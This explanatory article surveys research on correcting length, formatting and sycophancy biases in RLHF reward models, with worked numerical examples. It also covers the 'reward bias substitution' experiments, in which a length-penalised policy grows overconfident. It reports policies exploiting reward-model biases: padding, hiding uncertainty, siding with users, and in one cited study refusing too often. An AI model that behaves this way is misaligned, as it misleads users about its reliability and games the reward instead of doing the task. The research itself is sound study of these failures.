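Suppose a reward model scores the short brake answer 1.0 and the long one 2.0, and the curve predicts 0.4 and 1.8 for answers of those lengths. The long answer leads by 1.0, but length alone predicts a lead of 1.4. Subtracting the predicted lead from the actual one leaves −0.4, so the short answer ranks higher after the correction.

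The method needs no labels or training, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, the average absolute rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy rose most, by 3.11 points on average, when the researchers subtracted a fixed penalty per character before fitting the curve. Choosing DPO pairs with the corrected scores instead of the original ones raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and about 7 for Gemma 2 9B. However, Fein and colleagues later got weaker results with best-of-N.

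Huang and colleagues treat the curve as bias, which requires them to assume that answers of every length have the same true reward on average. If longer answers are better on average, the curve also includes that advantage, and the correction subtracts it along with the bias.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* builds a curve into training instead, with a method called FiMi-RM:

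1. Train an ordinary reward model, length bias included.
2. Train a small network that receives only an answer's length, so that its output r̂ correlates with the reward as strongly as possible.
3. Continue training the reward model on the Bradley-Terry loss plus |corr(r, r̂)|, and switch between the two networks every eight steps so that the curve keeps up with the changing scores.

Because r̂ can be nonlinear, the penalty also accounts for a reward that levels off for longer answers, as this one did beyond about 100 tokens. The researchers compared the method with others on Anthropic's dialogue data. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5 7B, with win rates measured against the model before DPO.

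| | Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Length-controlled win rate after DPO | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 174 |

Overall accuracy was close to 70% for all four. By the same calculation as before, the ordinary model picked the longer answer in roughly 65% of pairs and FiMi-RM in roughly 57%, close to the 58% rate for people. If that rate is the right standard, the correction doesn't seem to have overshot on these data. With Gemma 2 9B, the gain was smaller, from 57.4% to 59.5%.

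### Prompts that ask for length

A single curve treats every prompt alike, although extra words help on some prompts and hurt on others. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate by ignoring the legitimate influence of length on people's preferences. Their model includes a component that analyzes the prompt and adjusts how much length counts toward the reward. They report less verbosity and better answers overall. The approach still depends on the data used to train that component. If annotators are most easily impressed by padding on medical questions, their choices will make it look as if medical questions need long answers.

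Sometimes the prompt states the right length. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, noticed that fine-tuned language models often fail to follow such instructions, even though length strongly affects the preferences they learn. Their *response-conditioned* Bradley-Terry model keeps the answer fixed and compares two prompts:

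P(answer y suits prompt x₁ better than x₂) = σ(r(x₁, y) − r(x₂, y))

The two-hundred-word brake answer suits "Explain in at most 300 words how to stop my brakes squealing" better than it suits the same request with a 100-word limit. The answer is the same for both prompts, so any bonus the model gives to long answers regardless of the prompt cancels, and the model can get this comparison right only by relating the answer's length to the instruction.

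For the same reason, such a comparison can't by itself remove a general bonus for length that the model learned elsewhere. It gives the model another way to use length, as something a prompt can ask for. Cai and colleagues apply the idea to reward models and DPO, and report less length bias and better adherence to length instructions. Corrections that aim for a score unrelated to length don't try to improve that adherence.

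### Hiding a feature from the score

Correlation can miss a strong dependence. Suppose a reward model gives medium-length answers 1 point and both short and long ones 0. If the three lengths are evenly spaced and equally common, the correlation between length and score is zero, although length determines the score completely. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only when the two are independent. In this example it is 0.92 bits.

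Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, use it to define a correction called DIR. Let b record how the two answers in a pair differ in some suspect feature, for instance which one is longer. The aim is to maximize

I(predicted preference; prompt and answers) − λ · I(predicted preference; b)

where I is mutual information and λ sets the strength of the correction. Exact values are out of reach for a large network, so the researchers work with bounds. For the first part, this leads back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For the other, an extra network learns to predict b from the hidden states of the two answers, and the estimate is the average of

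log q(this pair's b | hidden states) − log q(another pair's b | hidden states)

where q is the probability that the extra network assigns. If the hidden states reveal nothing about b, the difference averages out to zero. The reward model trains to shrink it while the extra network keeps learning, much as in the adversarial model that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used to hide the type of prompt.

Since b compares two answers to the same prompt, the model can't satisfy this penalty by shifting all of a prompt's scores together, as it could with ODIN's penalty. The feature also doesn't have to be a number. Li and colleagues report that the method reduced biases toward length, sycophancy and formatting, and that it produced better policies.

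However, the penalty is stricter than it needs to be, because it removes b from the hidden states and not just from the score. If it succeeded completely, the reward model could no longer detect which answer was longer, so it couldn't check whether either one kept to a 100-word limit. And if thorough answers tend to be longer, hidden states that represent thoroughness also carry information about length, so the penalty discourages the model from representing thoroughness.

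### When the true factors can be recovered

Separating a spurious feature from everything else may be impossible even with unlimited data, because different sets of hidden factors can produce the same texts. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems about when this separation is possible.

In both, hidden variables such as correctness or padding lie behind each text. For the first theorem, the developer has a *surrogate* S, a measurable sign of the spurious feature, such as the answer's length. The hidden variables fall into two groups: Z_C, which is statistically independent of S, and Z_S, which is not. The theorem says that the texts and the surrogate together are enough to recover Z_C, up to a reversible recoding, under these assumptions:

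- The text determines the hidden variables uniquely.
- S affects Z_S strongly enough. For any set of hidden values that can't be described through Z_C alone, there are two values of S under which its probability differs.

The developer then trains the reward model only on Z_C. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that Z_C contains all true quality. If thorough answers tend to be longer, then thoroughness depends statistically on S, so it belongs to Z_S by definition and the reward model never receives it. The method keeps all of the true signal only if that signal is independent of length.

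To test a practical version of the correction, the researchers used questions in which the user offers a tentative answer. They added "Yes, you are right" mostly to correct answers in the training data, then weakened or reversed this pattern in the test data. In the worst test condition, the corrected reward model was 63% accurate, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. That is still low for a choice between two answers. Both reward models were small networks built on BERT, a language model from 2018.

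The other theorem does without a surrogate and relies on differences between annotators. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, plus noise, and the theorem recovers the variables that all annotators share. This requires texts and weights varied enough to tell the variables apart. The shared variables are the right ones if two more conditions hold:

- Every annotator cares about every genuine quality.
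- No spurious feature appeals to all of them.

Tastes that annotators don't share are removed, such as one annotator's liking for long answers and another's for emojis, but if everyone likes long answers, length counts as a genuine quality. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training can't average away shared tastes either, so this theorem doesn't help with the problem that prompted most of this research. The experiments cover only the version with a surrogate.

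### Switching off formatting features

A finished reward model can also be corrected through its activations. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used on preference data. Other researchers had already trained autoencoders for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the starting point for many reward models.

GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, each with a copy that had the same words but no markup. For every feature, the researchers measured how much more active it was on the Markdown version and computed

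average difference / (variability of the difference + a small constant)

after rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1. A feature with an average difference of 0.5 and a variability of 0.1 scores about 5, while one with 0.8 and 0.4 scores about 2. The formula therefore favors features that respond to formatting every time over those that sometimes respond strongly. The method sets the ten highest-scoring features to zero whenever the reward model reads an answer, then rebuilds the activations from the remaining features.

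Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench Hard rose by an average of 7.3 points, while overall performance stayed about the same. Most of the top candidates were in layers 1 to 3, near the input, where a network still processes mainly symbols and local patterns. These layers are within the first ten, where the autoencoders work well. In later layers they reconstruct activations poorly, probably because reward training changed those layers too much. A feature that depends on the meaning of a whole answer, such as flattery, may not be detectable in the early layers. Sun and colleagues also report that suppressing the difference in activations without an autoencoder severely damages performance, because formatting overlaps with other information in the activations.

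Even when the edit works as intended, it removes the preference for formatting on every prompt, including requests for how-to guides, where a numbered list helps the reader.

### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues use a simpler edit, at the last hidden state. It takes a few hundred pairs of texts and no autoencoder. For length, each pair consists of a concise correct solution to a school math problem and a much longer version of the same solution. Subtracting the average hidden state of the concise solutions from that of the verbose ones, and rescaling the result to length 1, gives a direction p. This *difference of means* is the direction in which hidden states move, on average, when a solution becomes more verbose. The method then removes each hidden state's component along p:

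h′ = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, nothing remains of that component.

Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose verbose solutions differ from concise ones by (3, 4) on average, and the head computes the score as 2h₁ − 2h₂. Dividing the difference by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). For a concise correct answer at h = (2, 1), p · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the method subtracts 2p = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6).

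| | Hidden state | Score | After projection | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 2.8 |
| Correct, verbose | (5, 5) | 0.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 2.8 |
| Wrong, concise | (1.6, 1.3) | 0.6 | (0.4, −0.3) | 1.4 |

This reward model penalizes verbosity so heavily that the verbose correct answer scores below the wrong one. After the projection, the two correct answers coincide and both score above the wrong one. The concise correct answer scores 1.4 points above the wrong one both before and after the projection, because those two states have the same component along p.

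The head is a weighted sum, so the whole correction is to replace its weights (2, −2) with (2.24, −1.68), which have no component along p. This adds no computation when the model scores an answer.

### Verbose solutions on GSM8K

The researchers applied the projection to five reward models. Each model scored wrong and correct answers to questions from the math set GSM8K. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, and the correct ones were either concise (171 words) or verbose (477 words). Each cell shows how often the correct answer scored higher than the wrong one, before and after the projection.

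| | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older, not curated against length) | 49.5% / 45.8% | 83.7% / 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% / 78.9% | 67.5% / 75.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B | 84.9% / 84.5% | 71.0% / 81.4% |
| Allen AI Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% / 81.9% | 56.2% / 75.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% / 75.3% | 67.7% / 69.8% |

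DeBERTa can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths are similar, so its 83.7% accuracy comes from favoring the longer answer. The four newer models, whose developers curated the training data to counter length bias, overcorrect and lose between 7.5 and 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution is verbose. Errors in the verbose solutions may explain part of that drop, since a small language model wrote them. But the projection recovers much of the lost accuracy in three of the four models, which would be very unlikely if the extra text were simply wrong.

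The same method therefore corrects errors in both directions, whereas a length penalty would have made the newer models worse. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers show that the loss is smaller than five points, but this is a loose test because five points is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

### Hedged answers

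Reward models also penalize correct answers that express doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of a correct answer made the models less likely to rank it above a direct wrong answer. The rate fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. Training a policy on such scores would reward it for hiding uncertainty.

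Projecting out the direction between hedged and direct answers reduced the drop to less than 2 points in every model. It also revealed that a model's preference for direct wording could depend on whether it knew the answer, which the bias had hidden. Before the correction, Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B nearly always preferred direct wording to hedged wording on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Afterwards, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer on 65% of the questions it could answer and 34% of those it got wrong. However, another Skywork model still preferred direct wording on math questions it got wrong.

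Removing too much can destroy this signal. Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers, then measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it could answer the question. For Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 when they fully projected out the direction for stated confidence (α = 1). For the Llama version, it started at 0.35, stayed there at half strength, and fell to 0.13 at full strength. The direction contained mostly bias in the Qwen model but a good deal of knowledge in the Llama model.

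### Why sycophancy resisted

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added "I think the answer is" and a suggested answer to each question. They kept only the questions that a reward model got right without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still scored an answer that agreed with it higher in 24% to 63% of cases.

The projection used the direction between agreeing and disagreeing answers, and it reduced helpful agreement along with the harmful kind. On MMLU, the Allen AI model's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 50% to 36%, but on questions it couldn't answer alone, its agreement with correct suggestions fell from 83% to 37%. On GSM8K, its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%.

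In the two-dimensional example, this would happen if agreeing with a mistaken user and agreeing with a correct one both moved the hidden state by (3, 4), because erasing that direction would erase both. To test whether the two kinds of agreement look different inside the models, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate them. It ranked a random example of one kind above a random example of the other between 49% and 77% of the time, where 50% is chance. For verbose and concise answers, the figure was 84% to 100%, and removing a single direction brought it close to chance in most models.

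Fein and colleagues therefore distinguish biases that a linear edit can fix, such as those toward length and against hedging, from biases it can't, such as the preference for particular models' writing styles. In all five reward models, the score for a text correlated with how likely Qwen2.5 7B was to write it relative to other language models, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. Fein and colleagues argue that this preference depends too much on the prompt and is too mixed up with content for one direction to capture it.

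### What each method must know in advance

Almost all of these methods require someone to name the spurious feature first. They differ in what else the developer must supply and in what must be true for the correction not to change how the model rewards real quality.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN, FiMi-RM, Huang and colleagues' calibration | The length of each answer | Length is unrelated to quality on average |
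| Bu and colleagues' adaptive model | Prompts that call for different lengths | The model can learn from people's choices what a prompt needs |
| Response-conditioned Bradley-Terry | Prompts with length instructions | Length matters mainly where a prompt asks for it |
| DIR | A label for the feature on every training pair | The feature is unrelated to true preference |
| Ng and colleagues, with a surrogate | A measurable sign of the feature | Every genuine quality is independent of that sign |
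| Ng and colleagues, without one | Separate judgments from varied annotators | No spurious feature appeals to all of them |
| SteerRM | Answers with and without the feature, and a sparse autoencoder | A few internal features carry it and little else |
| Fein and colleagues' projection | Answers with and without the feature | One direction carries it and little else |

Writing matched versions of an answer takes more work than counting words, but if the rewriter changes nothing else, the versions can be used to distinguish padding from useful steps, which a word count can't do. SteerRM and the projection can therefore work even where longer or better-formatted answers are usually better. Their weakness is that the network may use the same direction for the bias and for something valuable, as it did with agreement.

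A developer who knows which feature to remove also has to decide how much of it to remove. In the tests of stated confidence, the best correction strength differed between models, and Fein and colleagues could find it only because they had questions with known answers. Developers rely on reward models most for advice, explanation and conversation, where questions often have no known answers.

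## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Removing too much of one feature from a reward can also change how a policy uses the others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also got more factual questions wrong and stated more confidence in its answers. They call this failure *reward bias substitution* because correcting one bias pushes the policy toward another.

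### Twelve training runs

The policy was Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and the reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt, here four, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They subtracted a length penalty from each score:

reward = r − λ · tokens / 100

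With λ = 8, an answer of 200 tokens loses 16 points and one of 150 tokens loses 12. The researchers tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, running each value four times and changing only the random seed. Each run lasted 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts.

They then gave each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which it answered with a single letter, and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which it answered in its own words. For TriviaQA, the model also stated the probability that its answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked these answers against the reference answers. A sycophancy test measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer after the user questioned it.

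| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Training without a penalty barely changed TriviaQA accuracy or stated confidence, so the penalty caused the changes at λ = 8. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct. The chance that a random correct answer had higher stated confidence than a random wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

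The model's overconfidence, measured as the gap between its average stated confidence and its accuracy, grew from 24 to 43 points. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 added points, and higher confidence for the other four.

The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The choice of 1,000 questions would explain only a much narrower interval, so the four runs must have differed a great deal. The researchers also did not check whether the penalized model refused to answer more often. They consider that unlikely, but the accuracy figures can't rule it out because a refusal would count as a wrong answer.

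### How removing a reward for length can raise confidence

An invented example shows how correcting one feature can change another. Suppose a reward model gives an answer one point for each standard deviation of length, confidence and quality. In the starting model's answers, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because longer answers hedge more, and 0.3 with quality, because they contain more useful detail. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

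If the features are normally distributed, the optimal policy shifts a feature's average by a sum divided by β. Each term in the sum is a reward weight multiplied by the correlation between that weight's feature and the one being shifted. With β = 1, average confidence shifts by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, where the 1 comes from its own weight and the −0.5 from the weight on length.

| Reward weight on length | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
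|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uncorrected) | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| 0 (length removed) | −0.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| −1 (length penalized) | −1.2 | +1.5 | +0.7 |

The reward for length had limited the policy's confidence, because longer answers earned more reward and tend to hedge. Without that reward, confidence rises further, even though the reward model gives confidence the same weight as before. Quality still improves over the starting model, but by less than when length was rewarded.

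Something similar may have happened in the experiment. Reward models often score hedged answers lower, and hedging makes answers longer, so a length penalty adds to the training pressure against hedging. But Lamparth and colleagues did not measure how much the Skywork model favored confident answers in these runs, so this explanation remains untested.

The experiment is better evidence about forcing a model to be brief than about removing a bias toward length. The researchers chose λ by hand instead of estimating how much the reward model favored length. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, though a limit of 256 tokens per answer during training may have held them back. A penalty of λ = 4 returned answers to about their original length, with changes in accuracy and confidence too small to distinguish from chance. The clear damage appeared at λ = 8, which made answers shorter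 than they had been before training.

### Two distributions and four outcomes

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as the pairs in RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues call this set the *audit distribution*. The *policy-induced distribution* consists of the answers a policy writes after being optimized against the reward model. A correction can make scores independent of length on the audit answers and still have unwanted effects on the policy's answers.

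A correction is classified by comparing a policy optimized against the corrected reward with one optimized against the original reward. The two criteria are the change in average true reward and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the targeted one has changed.

| | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rises | Success | Contaminated success |
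| True reward falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

If true reward stays the same but another spurious feature changes, the result counts as neutral substitution. If neither changes, the correction had no effect that the classification can detect.

A length correction might make answers more useful overall but also more flattering. A developer who looked only at overall quality would miss the increase in flattery.

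Overcorrection can occur because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker version would improve the policy, or because the feature carries real value, in which case even a partial correction may do harm. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a range of strengths to tell which is the cause.

They classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution, taking TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as a spurious feature. The label means only that confidence rose and accuracy fell, not that one caused the other. Stating a probability of 84% instead of 80% does not by itself make an answer wrong, and the penalty may have damaged accuracy directly. If MMLU accuracy were the true reward instead, the same runs would count as neutral substitution.

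### Why a fixed test set can't settle the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from audit answers can always distinguish the four outcomes, even if the developer knows the true reward of every audit answer. Such scores include ranking accuracy, win rates and correlations with length.

The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the audit answers the same and changes only the starting model. The table adapts this construction to the example above, in which the correction removes the reward for length. Its last two numerical columns compare the policies trained with and without the correction.

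| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The correlations describe each starting model's own answers. The audit answers come from a different source, so each audit score is the same in all four cases. A developer could add more audit answers, or test them for more features, and still not know which case applies.

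The theorem shows that an audit can fail, but it doesn't show that audits usually do. It also assumes that the audit answers don't come from the starting model. If they do, and the developer knows β, she can estimate what the trained policy will write by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). That estimate is unreliable when the trained policy favors answers that the starting model rarely produces.

Audit scores carry some information in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policies' results under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. These figures are approximate because the study used another reward model in place of the true reward.

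A second theorem says what would be enough. A developer can always identify the outcome if she knows how the correction changes the policy's average true reward and the average of every other spurious feature. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since these are the quantities that define the outcomes. It also requires two things that developers rarely have:

- **The true reward of the policies' answers.** If a developer could measure this reliably, she would have much less need for a reward model. In practice she has to use substitutes, such as questions with known answers or an independent judge.
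- **A complete list of spurious features.** A test of length, confidence and sycophancy can't detect a shift toward, say, invented quotations. Lamparth and colleagues accept that such a test can establish only that no substitution occurred among the features it measured.

The classification also uses averages, so it could miss a correction that made half of the answers more confident and the other half less so.

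### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two length corrections. Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts a fitted curve, and Fein and colleagues' projection removes a direction from the hidden state. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models picked the best one with and without each correction.

On AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The table gives these within-prompt correlations and the length-controlled win rate of the corrected selection against the uncorrected one.

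| | Correlation: uncorrected | Calibration | Projection | Win rate: calibration | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen AI Llama 3.1 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

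This is likely because the calibration fits a single curve to answers from many prompts. Some prompts get answers that are both longer and higher-scoring, so the curve rises more steeply with length than the reward model's scores do among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the curve then leaves a bias against length. On GSM8K math problems, the calibration instead left a bias toward length, presumably because hard problems get long answers with low scores, which makes the curve slope downward.

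The calibration had mostly small effects on the selected answers. Win rates stayed within two points of 50%. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for the answers that the Allen AI model selected, and the other four results changed by less than a point. The researchers used the default strength, although Huang and colleagues had reported better results with a stronger setting.

The projection did better, with higher win rates for four of the five reward models. It had an advantage because the researchers estimated its direction from long and short answers to the same prompt. Several of the researchers, including Fein and Lamparth, had also developed the projection. But they report that it clearly failed with the Allen AI model, where the win rate fell to 46.2%.

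These tests did not track confidence, sycophancy or any other spurious feature, so they can't distinguish substitution from overcorrection in the cases where results got worse. They do show that a correction can pass a pooled test of length bias and still leave, or even increase, the bias that best-of-N acts on.

### Shorter answers that side with the user

A length correction can affect sycophancy only if sycophancy is related to answer length. To measure this relationship, Lamparth and colleagues used existing data from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They took posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, along with 14,375 answers from eight language models. An AI judge had labeled whether each answer endorsed what the poster did.

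Endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post (95% confidence interval 109 to 140). Perhaps it takes fewer words to reassure someone than to explain what they did wrong. If so, a reward that favors short answers could also favor siding with the user.

The result depends on how one measures sycophancy. In reply to a separate question, the models also gave a simple verdict on each post. When that verdict cleared the post's author, the models' answers were only 15 characters shorter, a difference that could be due to chance. The two measures agreed on 72% of answers. Lamparth and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that the link reversed when people and AI judges disagreed, but this claim is not in the current version of the paper.

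The GRPO experiment found no significant change in sycophancy, even at λ = 8. However, it tested whether the model gave in to objections, which is different from endorsing someone's conduct, and the model already gave in most of the time before training.

### Thirty methods without the necessary measurements

Lamparth and colleagues examined whether developers already check for substitution by surveying 30 published works on correcting preference-trained models, including many of the methods for editing training pairs and reward models. None of these works reports enough information to establish a clean success.

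- In five, the policy got worse in at least one setting. For the calibration and the projection, that evidence comes only from the re-tests.
- In twelve, the policy improved, but the researchers did not track a stated list of other spurious features.
- The other thirteen do not isolate or measure the correction's effect on a policy's true reward.

None of the 30 works measured confidence in a policy's answers, though a few of the twelve came closer than the rest. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, tracked both length and refusals for Crome. Best-of-N selection with Crome led to refusals of harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than selection with the uncorrected reward model.

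The twelve improvements may all be clean successes, since missing measurements are not evidence that the corrections failed. The survey also applies a standard that did not exist when most of the researchers ran their experiments.

The closest parallel to the GRPO result comes from Miao and colleagues, whose work the survey also discusses. They applied a length penalty of the same form while training three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO. The policies still got worse late in training, and the remaining problem was that they were too cautious and refused too often. This looks like a shift to a feature the penalty did not target, but Miao and colleagues illustrated the excessive caution with examples and did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalized policy.

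### What to check after a correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a correction test it on a policy as well as on a benchmark:

- **Optimize against the corrected reward.** Use best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run, and have something other than the reward model judge the quality of the answers.
- **Track other features.** Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the policy's answers, with and without the correction.
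- **Measure bias within prompts.** Pooled correlations can mislead, as they did for the calibration.
- **Report the spread of scores before and after.** Removing a feature usually changes the spread, so the policy may move further or less far from its starting point for reasons unrelated to the bias.
- **Use at least two starting models from different families.** The impossibility proof shows that the same correction can help one and harm another.
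- **Vary the audit answers used to estimate the correction.** In a simulation with a reward that curves with length, the estimated weight on length was 1.0 on answers of average length and −1.4 on much shorter ones. Using one estimate instead of the other changed the outcome from substitution to contaminated success.

The GRPO experiment follows only some of these recommendations. It tracks all three features in the policy's answers, but it uses only one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. A larger model might lose less accuracy under the same penalty, or a different reward model might push the policy toward a feature other than confidence.

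No one appears to have independently replicated the result or published a reply yet. A post on the forum LessWrong, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, describes a separate experiment that trained a Qwen3 model with length penalties of several strengths. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2025 math competition held up, and the experimenters saw no sign of collapse. This is compatible with the Llama result, where accuracy on MMLU also held up and the damage appeared only on questions that the model had to answer in its own words.

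*BiasReducer* (2026), a later correction for reward models, comes closer to the recommended tests. Its developers used the corrected reward model for both best-of-N and GRPO, with policies from two model families, including the same Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Claude Sonnet 5 independently judged the answers for quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy. It did not judge confidence, so the evaluation could miss a change like the one the length penalty produced.
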